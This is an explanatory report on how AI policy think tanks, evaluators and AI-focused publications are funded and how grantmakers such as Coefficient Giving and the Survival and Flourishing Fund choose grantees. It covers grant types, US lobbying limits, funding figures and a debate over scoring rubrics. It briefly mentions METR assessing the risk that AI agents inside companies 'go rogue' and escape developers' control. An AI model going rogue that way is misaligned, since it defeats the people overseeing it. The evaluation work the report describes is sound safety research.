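# How AI policy research organisations are funded and how the quality of their work is judged

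## What are these organisations, and who pays for them?

AI policy research organisations study how artificial intelligence is developing, what harm it could do, and how governments and companies might respond. Nearly all of them are nonprofits. They sell little, so they depend on funders, which can be people, foundations, companies or governments. The organisations and people that receive the money are called grantees. One funder supplies well over half of the recorded philanthropic money for AI safety, which is work to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control.

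### Kinds of organisation

The most familiar kind is the think tank, which writes reports and briefs officials. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University in Washington, has worked on AI and national security since 2019. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) lists a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by China's military, testimony to committees of both houses of Congress, a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research, and free data tools on scientific papers and chip supply chains. Some of the work happens in private briefings, which leave outsiders little to inspect. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, works only on AI. It covers technical standards, international agreements and compute governance, which means controlling the chips and data centres that AI needs.

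Data and forecasting groups produce numbers that think tanks and officials use in their arguments. Epoch AI, for example, tracks AI models, chips and data centres, and builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It says on its *Funders* page that it does not make policy recommendations, so it might publish an estimate of how many developers a proposed rule would cover, but it will not urge anyone to adopt the rule.

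Evaluators test AI models or review a developer's safety claims. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks largely on their own. Unlike a think tank, an evaluator usually needs the cooperation of the company it studies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside those companies go rogue.

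Advocacy groups press for a particular outcome, though they differ from think tanks only in degree. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, calls itself a policy research institute but also aims to hold the technology industry accountable and to "catalyze energy towards action" with a coalition of allies. Magazines, newsletters and blogs bring the arguments to more readers, and some of them also depend on grants. In June 2025 a grantmaker on Manifund, an online platform where donors publicly fund projects, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for AI bloggers at the magazine *Asterisk*.

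### Why so few have customers

None of these groups has an easy way to charge for its work. Once a report on chip exports is online, a congressional aide can use it without paying. The public stands to gain most from a good law, but there is no practical way to bill everyone who benefits. Economists call such things public goods, and markets tend to supply too few of them. Evaluators do have an obvious customer, the AI company whose model they test, but a company that pays for its own evaluation can influence the evaluator. Partly for this reason, METR takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models.

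Epoch AI comes closest to running a business. *What is Epoch* presents the group's tracking of models and hardware as both a public good and a paid service. Epoch AI's clients since 2024 include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital, and the British government. The group tries to charge them at least what industry consultants charge, to avoid accidentally subsidising them, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly free research. Even so, most of its money comes from grants and donations.

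### Grants and tax status

Grants come in two basic forms: general support, which the grantee may spend on any of its work, and project grants, which pay for one stated piece of work. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* grant provided $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and policy work. It has given Epoch AI both kinds of grant, including $22.7 million of general support in October 2026 and $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres.

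Who chooses an organisation's next topic depends largely on the type of grant. With general support, a director can drop a line of work that is no longer productive and start another the same week. A project grant requires the organisation to do the work it proposed, which suits a funder who wants that work but is unsure about the rest of the organisation.

General support does not make an organisation independent if nearly all of it comes from one funder. Epoch AI, for example, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The listed donations from Coefficient total $47.8 million since June 2022, and those from everyone else total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient accounts for about 96% of the itemised amount. Its share of Epoch's total income must be lower, because the list omits smaller donations and gives no amounts for one Schmidt Sciences grant or for paid contracts.

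CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by size of contribution instead of giving exact amounts. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the band above $10 million. Six donors, including Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia gave smaller sums. The top band has no upper limit, so it doesn't show how far above $10 million Open Philanthropy's funding went. When CSET's main funder enlarged its grant, the centre announced that this took its total funding past $100 million over five years.

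In the United States, tax law also limits what a grantee may do with the money. Research groups are usually 501(c)(3) organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the charity must stay out of election campaigns and may lobby only a little. As Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress, lobbying must form "no substantial part" of the charity's activities, a phrase with no fixed numerical meaning. A charity that wants a numerical limit can elect a spending test, but a legal scholar found in 2012 that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had done so.

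Under the spending test, a charity's lobbying allowance depends on how much it spends on its purposes, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance is 20% of the first $500,000, with the rate falling in steps to 5% on spending above $1.5 million, and the total is capped at $1 million a year. A think tank that spends $5 million could therefore spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5% of the remaining $3.5 million. One that spends $50 million could spend $1 million on lobbying, or 2% of its spending. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess for that year, and one that exceeds it persistently over four years can lose its tax exemption.

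Under these limits, a think tank can still give legislators a great deal of material, because nonpartisan analysis need not count as lobbying and testimony at a committee's official request generally does not.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, and it may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. However, its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Groups that want both tax-deductible donations and unlimited lobbying sometimes run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side. A small group can also use another organisation's tax status, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. IAPS, for example, operates under Rethink Priorities, a California 501(c)(3) whose board oversees IAPS and whose staff handle its operations.

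Chung notes that US law generally keeps the names of a nonprofit's large donors out of public view. CSET and Epoch AI publish their donor lists voluntarily, and an organisation that doesn't publish one may not be breaking any rule.

### How the money arrived

Hardly any philanthropists took AI risk seriously when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began funding work on it in 2015. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early grants felt highly speculative because the field lacked trained people and a clear strategy. One of them, a $250,000 grant in 2019, went to a student side project that had five fellows in its first cohort. The project, now called MATS, trains around 100 researchers per cohort. Other funders started in the same years, including the Long-Term Future Fund (2017), Longview Philanthropy (2018) and the Survival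 and Flourishing Fund (2019).

The FTX Future Fund, a very large donor funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave out about $19 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November. Grantees lost money they had planned around, and some had to give back what they had already received.

The next surge in funding came from existing donors. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and most of the large funders expect to give far more again in 2026. Not all small funds grew. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers attributed this partly to institutional friction over grants to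 individuals, to companies and to work close to policy. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. In the version of the bulletin on the forum LessWrong, the compiler remarks that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from new donors. The one large new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### The safety funders in figures

Manifund compiles the bulletin from public records, job advertisements, private communications and some guesswork. The table below gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, with the four smallest funds in one row and the sums added.

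| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | $30m | $100m |
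| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund; Tallinn and Moskovitz among the donors | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
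| Manifund, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Transformative AI Fund | Small and early-stage grants | $7m | $33m |
| Sum | | $566m | $1,852m |

These funders have different priorities. Schmidt Sciences mostly pays for academic research, and much of its wider AI funding is meant to speed up the technology. Macroscopic cares about misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, favours restrictions on AI, including liability laws and off-switches. Astralis concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

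Coefficient seems to have provided about 70% of the funding in 2025, though the data don't support a more precise figure. Its $409 million is 72% of the $566 million in the 2025 column. Replacing the $409 million with the $351 million that Coefficient itself reports for the year gives 69%. The rows also overlap: when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes its own grants, the same dollar can be counted twice. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the picture. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and including its grants would lower Coefficient's share slightly.

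Coefficient's share drops to 54% in the 2026 forecasts. Much of the drop comes from the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, without which the share is 62%. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

The figure goes back up slightly if we count by donor instead of by organisation. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and funds Coefficient, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. An applicant who goes to either fund for a second opinion may therefore still receive his money.

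Other figures are less certain than a table suggests. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it supports, including animal welfare. The $200 million for Longview comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual totals. Manifund describes its totals for funders that do not report as "our best guesses" in the notes to Trace, its database of grants.

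The larger limitation for policy research is that the table covers AI safety as a whole, so its totals combine funding for think tanks with funding for laboratory research, training programmes and career grants. It also omits most government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. The table doesn't show how much money goes to policy work, or whether Coefficient's share of that money is higher or lower than 70%.

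Coefficient Giving's published figures do not show how much of its money goes to AI policy research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where fieldbuilding means training, events and other ways of bringing people into the work. Biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. The description of the AI totals does not mention policy, but the post cites a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI as an example of the expansion, so the totals probably include at least some work that informs policy.

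Manifund calculated its higher 2025 figure by adding together two lists of grants on Coefficient's website: $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk more broadly. It warns that the public lists understate Coefficient's AI giving. Three large grants from 2026 are missing from them: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to the laboratory Redwood Research; and $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to about $240 million, roughly as much as the AI fund's list showed for 2026 to that point.

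A commitment can also cover several years of spending. The Redwood grant runs for two years and the Epoch renewal for three. Epoch's entry for October 2026, $22.7 million, is almost exactly a third of the renewal, so it is presumably the first annual instalment. Grantees will spend a good part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 during 2027 and 2028. Still, the growth is real and seems to have exceeded Coefficient's plans. In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

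### Funders with other priorities

A separate set of foundations came to AI from work on civil rights, democracy and labour. They worry more about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power than about losing control of AI. Most of their grants are not in Manifund's table.

In Europe, several funders pool their money. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund raised €10 million in 18 months and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to public interest groups in 27 countries. Those groups have campaigned for legal limits on biometric surveillance and social scoring, and for safety measures for children who use chatbots. The fund's partners include the Hewlett Foundation and the AI Collaborative, an initiative of the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. These sums are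 small by the standards of the safety funders; in August 2026, Coefficient committed more than twenty times the total the European fund had awarded.

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, jointly pledged $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, jobs and culture. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, about what Macroscopic or Astralis expects to give in 2026. Pledges in this field have a mixed record. The Navigation Fund, another foundation funded by technology money, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund's bulletin, the money seems not to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

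The two groups of funders overlap in places. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grants, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, fund meetings where leading scientists from around the world discuss how to reduce the risks of AI. The 2026 grant came from Packard's budget for democracy and rights. METR's donors include Packard and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and Hewlett funds both CSET and the European fund.

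## How do funders decide whom to support?

Funders of AI policy work get little feedback on their choices. A think tank's report may affect a law years later or not at all, and the disasters that safety funders most want to prevent have not happened. So funders rely on judgement, and their procedures differ mainly in whose judgement counts and what happens when informed people disagree. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates and recommends grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software to combine estimates from several outside recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores until it closed in August 2026.

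### Investigation by staff

Coefficient Giving employs grantmakers, who investigate proposals and recommend which to fund. Until early 2026, a policy group could apply through an open call on AI governance. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which was meant to take less than an hour, according to Coefficient's *Request for Proposals*. They typically heard back within three weeks, and most grants provided $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

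If a proposal looked promising, a grantmaker investigated it and wrote a recommendation for senior colleagues to approve. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance team, says that grantmakers can also change a proposal, and that people are wrong to picture only a choice between yes and no. A grantmaker can ask for more spending on one part of a plan and less on another, suggest a hire, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. The grantmaker also has to persuade colleagues who have had no time to study the area and may not see the case for a grant that seems obvious to the grantmaker.

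Coefficient has published six criteria for these grants. The planned work should follow from the applicant's theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the work is supposed to have an effect in the world. For a report on chip exports, the applicant might say which officials will read it and what they could do differently afterwards. Coefficient also considers the applicant's track record on similar projects and its strategic judgement, meaning its ability to make careful decisions under uncertainty. Applicants should know what could go wrong and which risks to deal with first. The budget should be cost-effective given the project's goals, and the project's financial scale should suit the fund.

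Coefficient weighs these criteria "holistically", without a fixed formula, so a new group with an excellent plan can beat an established group with a weak one. But two grantmakers could also apply the same criteria to the same proposal and reach different decisions, and the applicant could not tell which criterion decided it.

More and more of Coefficient's grants start without an application. In active grantmaking, staff look for a gap in the field, sketch a project that would fill it, recruit a founder and help the new organisation get started. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, writes that Coefficient wants somebody to start projects such as a scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He says active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.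 Coefficient closed the AI governance call to free up that time.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, is a partial replacement. It invites would-be founders to come forward and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on the project's stage. It is meant for new AI safety organisations, so it has limited use for an existing think tank that wants to hire a few more analysts.

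That think tank has few other places to apply. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis find most of their grantees through their own research, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. In Manifund's bulletin, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, 8% of the total for all listed funders. The 8% leaves out Coefficient, which still runs open calls for some kinds of work, such as training programmes and events.

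Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and that staff have dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. It chose that example itself, so the speed may not be typical.

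The case for speed is that AI could transform the world within a few years, which would make money more useful now than later. The change also puts decisions closer to the people who know most about each grant. But it gives fewer colleagues a chance to catch an investigator's mistake, although the largest grants may still need more than one extra signature. The grants are also getting larger, and most of Coefficient's global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

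### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves most of the judging to part-time recommenders from outside its staff. It calls its method the S-process (the S stands for simulation). According to its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications and then work through them with the funders in a series of meetings, using a shared app. The funders make the final decisions.

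For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve that shows how much the next dollar would be worth at every level of funding. The curve falls to zero where the applicant could make no good use of more money. The funders enter similar curves for the recommenders, which *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* describes as utility functions for deferring to each one. The software then simulates spending the budget a little at a time. Each small amount goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and from there to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. The calculation includes what the applicant has already received through other recommenders.

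In an invented example, a funder has $400,000 and three organisations have applied. The funder trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $200,000. For simplicity, the value of each extra dollar given to an organisation falls in a straight line, from *v* for the first dollar to zero at *m* dollars. After an organisation has received *x* dollars, the next dollar is therefore worth *v* × (1 − *x*/*m*).

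| Applicant (invented) | Ana: first dollar, useless at | Ben: first dollar, useless at | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 10, $400,000 | 2, $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Evaluator | 6, $300,000 | 5, $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Newsletter | 0 | 9, $300,000 | $150,000 |

Ana and Ben take turns allocating $50,000 at a time, with four turns each. Ana starts with the think tank, which lowers her estimate of the value of its next dollar from 10 to 8.75. Ben starts with the newsletter, and his estimate for it falls from 9 to 7.5. Ana gives the think tank all four of her grants, because even before the last one she values its next dollar at 6.25 and the evaluator's at 6. Ben gives the newsletter three grants. He then values its next dollar at 4.5 and the evaluator's at 5, so he gives his last $50,000 to the evaluator.

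The newsletter gets $150,000 even though Ana thinks it worthless. If the software had averaged the two sets of curves and spent the money wherever the average was highest, the newsletter would have received about $87,000 and the evaluator, which both recommenders quite like, about $153,000. The fund prefers the first result. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that excite at least one recommender, even if they don't excite everyone. The funder can still limit an enthusiast's influence by giving them less money to direct. If Ben directed only $100,000 and Ana $300,000, the newsletter would get $100,000.

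According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the recommenders vote on which applications to discuss first, discuss their estimates together, and can revise them until the last meeting. One well-informed participant can therefore greatly help or hurt an applicant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Jaan Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz the rest. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. The 2025 round also had twelve recommenders but totalled $34.33 million (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), so the average amount per recommender nearly doubled. The fund had expected its Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but it became the largest track, with $31.22 million. A further $10.40 million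 came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which, judging by its name, is an average of the human ones.

The round had problems. Applications closed on 22 April, but the results came out only on 30 September. Much of the trouble came from a conflict between the S-process, which lets one enthusiast get a project funded, and the wish to block projects that might do harm. In the example above, Ana can decline to fund the newsletter, but she can't stop Ben from funding it, even if she thinks it's dangerous. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, may refuse to handle a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagreed about whether they did.

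The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) clarified that this panel's opinions were only advice, after early messages had told recommenders that it could approve or veto grants. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. He also acknowledged delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that some applications they had recommended did not go through. After announcing the results, the fund withdrew one more grant because of the recipient's public statements.

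The panel creates a possible conflict of interest because some members may be judging their competitors. Its members are organisations that the company has previously worked with or recommended for funding, and the company especially values the opinions of those active in the same area as the proposed grant. Four of the nine members have agreed to be named, and recommenders see how many opinions were positive and negative but not who gave them. An applicant who is denied a grant after a negative review may never learn whether a competitor wrote it.

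Applicants to the fund can get money before the round is over through Speculation Grants. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out this way, and an applicant who gets a grant is guaranteed consideration in the full round. The fund also offers to match donations that an organisation raises elsewhere, partly to make grantees less dependent on it, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Lightcone Commons, the new pooled fund, is building its own version of the S-process that should take applicants and evaluators less time, and hopes to run a round every month.

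### Averaged scores, regrants and rapid grants

The Long-Term Future Fund had a simpler method. One of its managers assessed the benefits, drawbacks and cost of each application and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. This threshold was historically between 2.0 and 2.5, and the fund later raised it to 2.9. For example, hypothetical scores of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.7, which would have passed under the old threshold but not the new one, while three scores of 3 would have passed under both. Averaging therefore favours applications that nobody objects to, and a higher threshold strengthens this effect.

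The scores made applications comparable, but the fund had no list of factors that earned or lost points, so a 3 showed how much a manager liked an application but not why. Decisions could also be slow. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's former chair gives a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. The chair blamed the delays largely on managers working part-time alongside other jobs. When the fund closed, most of the $2.8 million it had set aside for existing applicants went into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

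In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who makes grants independently rather than through a committee. Manifund's regrantors do this publicly, sometimes within days. The platform as a whole had distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in 2026 by the start of November.

Rapid grants are smaller still. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants fill in a 15-minute form and get a decision in five days on average. Its 1,276 grants of all kinds average about $7,200. A funder can afford many mistakes with grants this small. The money can get a blogger or a researcher started, but a think tank with staff to pay needs other funding.

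### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published a long criticism of how these funders choose whom to support. Green-Lowe had led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. All five of the large funders discussed in the piece had turned the centre down, and it had just stopped operating for lack of money. Green-Lowe therefore had an obvious stake in the argument, but had also spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties.

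Those competitions used a written rubric that listed the criteria and the maximum number of points for each. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. A panel of independent judges scored the criteria that needed judgement, and the organisers averaged their scores. Applicants knew the rules in advance, and everyone could see the final scores.

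Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to do something similar. Grantmakers would state their criteria, weight each one and score every application. They could still overrule the total score if they wrote down why. Writing the reasons down would make it harder to favour a project just because it felt familiar. It would also let outsiders criticise the criteria and let applicants find out early if they had no chance.

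According to Green-Lowe, the funders don't do this partly because they have never seen it done. Green-Lowe reviewed the professional profiles of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nearly all of their philanthropic experience came from within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. A few had worked at ordinary charities, but Green-Lowe found none who had previously made grants at a traditional foundation. Public profiles can omit relevant experience, and they don't show how well someone chooses grants. Green-Lowe also thinks this background leads funders to prefer research to advocacy.

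Rejection letters are the most concrete evidence of how funders decide. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) praised the centre's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills. It found the centre's lobbying record better than expected, but still not strong enough. It also judged that the centre's counterfactual impact, the difference between what would happen with the grant and without it, fell short of an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. Open Philanthropy did not specify in the letter where the bar was or how far short the centre fell.

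The other funders explained less. Longview wrote that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard reply, citing the volume of applications. Macroscopic gave no reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund passed on anonymous comments, and one recommender admitted mainly following the opinions of people in Washington.

These letters are good evidence that the funders explained little, but they don't show whether the centre deserved the money. Other applicants have had similar experiences. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, said publicly that its engagement with Open Philanthropy's team was somewhat limited and that it had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. Green-Lowe sent a draft to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected details, but Green-Lowe says none of the corrections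 changed the main point.

Several grantmakers have defended the informal approach. One told Green-Lowe that grantees would game explicit targets. If a funder counted meetings with congressional offices, for example, an advocacy group could book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well, and letting the grantmaker overrule the result. Green-Lowe thinks few organisations would find it worthwhile to cheat a detailed rubric for a million-dollar grant, but that a billion-dollar grant would need much more care.

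Another defence is that the grants are too speculative to score. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent per dollar, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The manager later concluded that such calculations are very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to make their best guess. Green-Lowe replied that even an estimate within a factor of ten would be useful, and that grantmakers who can't produce one don't know enough to choose between individual projects.

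It is too much to expect grantmakers to estimate how far each team would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They may have good reason to think one team more capable than another without being able to make that estimate. New organisations also tend to do poorly on rubrics because they lack a track record. MATS, for example, would probably have scored badly on past results when Open Philanthropy first funded it as a student side project. But MATS is one of the successes the funder likes to mention, and nobody has published a comparable list of speculative grants that failed.

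The comparison with homelessness services also has a weakness. An apartment for a homeless family is valuable in itself, whereas a meeting with a congressional aide is valuable only if it leads to something. A rubric for policy work would have to reward proxies such as meetings, citations and edits to bills, so it could measure the wrong things precisely. Green-Lowe's argument is therefore stronger on openness than on accuracy. Scores might not lead to better choices, but a funder that told applicants which criterion they failed, and roughly by how much, would save them much guesswork.

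A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund gave another reason for not having common criteria, saying that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could then publish their own criteria. None of the procedural changes Coefficient announced in September 2026 concerns scoring or feedback, but it has added policy experience by hiring Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

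### Too few grantmakers

The funders' most practical defence is that they lack the staff. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and had little confidence in it, but nobody seems to have a better one. If that many people gave out the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each would be responsible for roughly $30 million to $60 million.

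Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals at Coefficient wait too long or fail because nobody had time to look at them properly. Muehlhauser likewise says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually sit in an account for another year. Both were writing to attract applicants for grantmaking jobs, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. Still, Coefficient did give up its open call on AI governance for lack of staff, which hurt grant applicants.

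Green-Lowe thinks that funders this rich should hire more people. A foundation that gives $100 million a year to AI governance and has ordinary overheads could spend about half a percent of its grants budget on two or more full-time staff to work on rubrics. One reply was that few competent people want the job full-time, and that part-timers take just as long to vet, do perhaps a quarter of the work and tend to leave sooner. Green-Lowe suggested hiring experienced staff from ordinary foundations to check budgets and performance targets, with part-time specialists to advise on the technical questions.

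Scott Alexander, a blogger who has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned whether the shortage was real in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. The fund's temporary recommenders spend a month or two looking into applicants, then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and whether the fund should stop if it doesn't. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he said could each make good use of another $10 million.

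Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may be looking for other funders so that it depends less on Coefficient, or waiting in Coefficient's queue. It may have developed new plans since its last grant, or have good uses for more money that still fall below Coefficient's standard. Muehlhauser also knew of information that counted against some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and wondered whether recommenders with more time would have chosen differently. One reader pointed out that Coefficient could share some of this information with the fund.

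Another commenter compared about 50 grantmakers with about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 people per grantmaker. The commenter asked why that was too few grantmakers, since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient answered that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them. That is reasonable for a funder that wants to create new organisations, but nobody knows the number, so the answer is hard to check.

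Funders could also save time by investigating less thoroughly. One commenter had the impression that AI safety funders were already less thorough than a year earlier, which would fit with Coefficient's shorter approvals.

The reasons for slow hiring partly support Green-Lowe's complaint about narrow backgrounds. Muehlhauser says that generalist jobs often suit new graduates, but that Coefficient needs experienced managers before it can hire many of them. In the reply to Alexander, Muehlhauser named four early-career hires who had done well. A reader of Muehlhauser's post noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. In September 2026 Coefficient still called staff time the main limit on its work and said it was hiring aggressively. By mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, though people could still register their interest.

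## How are publications and journalism about AI paid for?

Publications about AI have more sources of money than think tanks do. They can sell subscriptions and advertising, take on investors, or sell themselves to an AI company, as one talk show did in 2026. Grants still pay for much of the specialist coverage, and OpenAI has become a major donor to American newsrooms. Nearly all of these funders promise to stay out of editorial decisions. This promise, usually called a firewall, is meant to stop a funder from changing a story, but the funder can still choose who gets money and when to stop paying. It therefore helps to know who can hire and fire at each outlet and who can renew its funding.

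### Outlets that live on grants

*Transformer* covers AI for people in government and industry. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, its main funder is Coefficient Giving and its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and pays reporters. Funders don't choose or review its stories, and it also claims editorial independence from Tarbell. It accepts no advertising, bars its staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover, and promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. It openly states its view that AI may radically reshape society in the coming decades and that the risks could be large.

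Tarbell publishes Transformer, so it can presumably hire and fire the outlet's staff. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, began with a Tarbell residency in 2024 that became a permanent job there. Coefficient can't fire anyone, but it could probably close Transformer by not renewing its grants to Tarbell, which has little other money. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Manifund's grants database, records $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient gave $23.1 million (89%) and Jaan Tallinn gave 8%.

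Subscriptions could not easily replace these grants. On a fundraising page from 2025, the Tarbell Center reported about 6,000 subscribers for Transformer and hoped to reach 40,000, with a staff of five. If one in twenty of those 40,000 paid $100 a year, Transformer would earn $200,000, enough to pay perhaps two reporters.

Grants also support the magazine *Asterisk*. Its Manifund grant was only for the bloggers' fellowship, so the donor could end the fellowship without closing the magazine. Proof News, which does data-driven reporting, thanks six donors on its website, including the Sloan Foundation and the search company DuckDuckGo. Having several donors is safer than relying on one, but the list doesn't give amounts, so one donor could still be providing most of the money.

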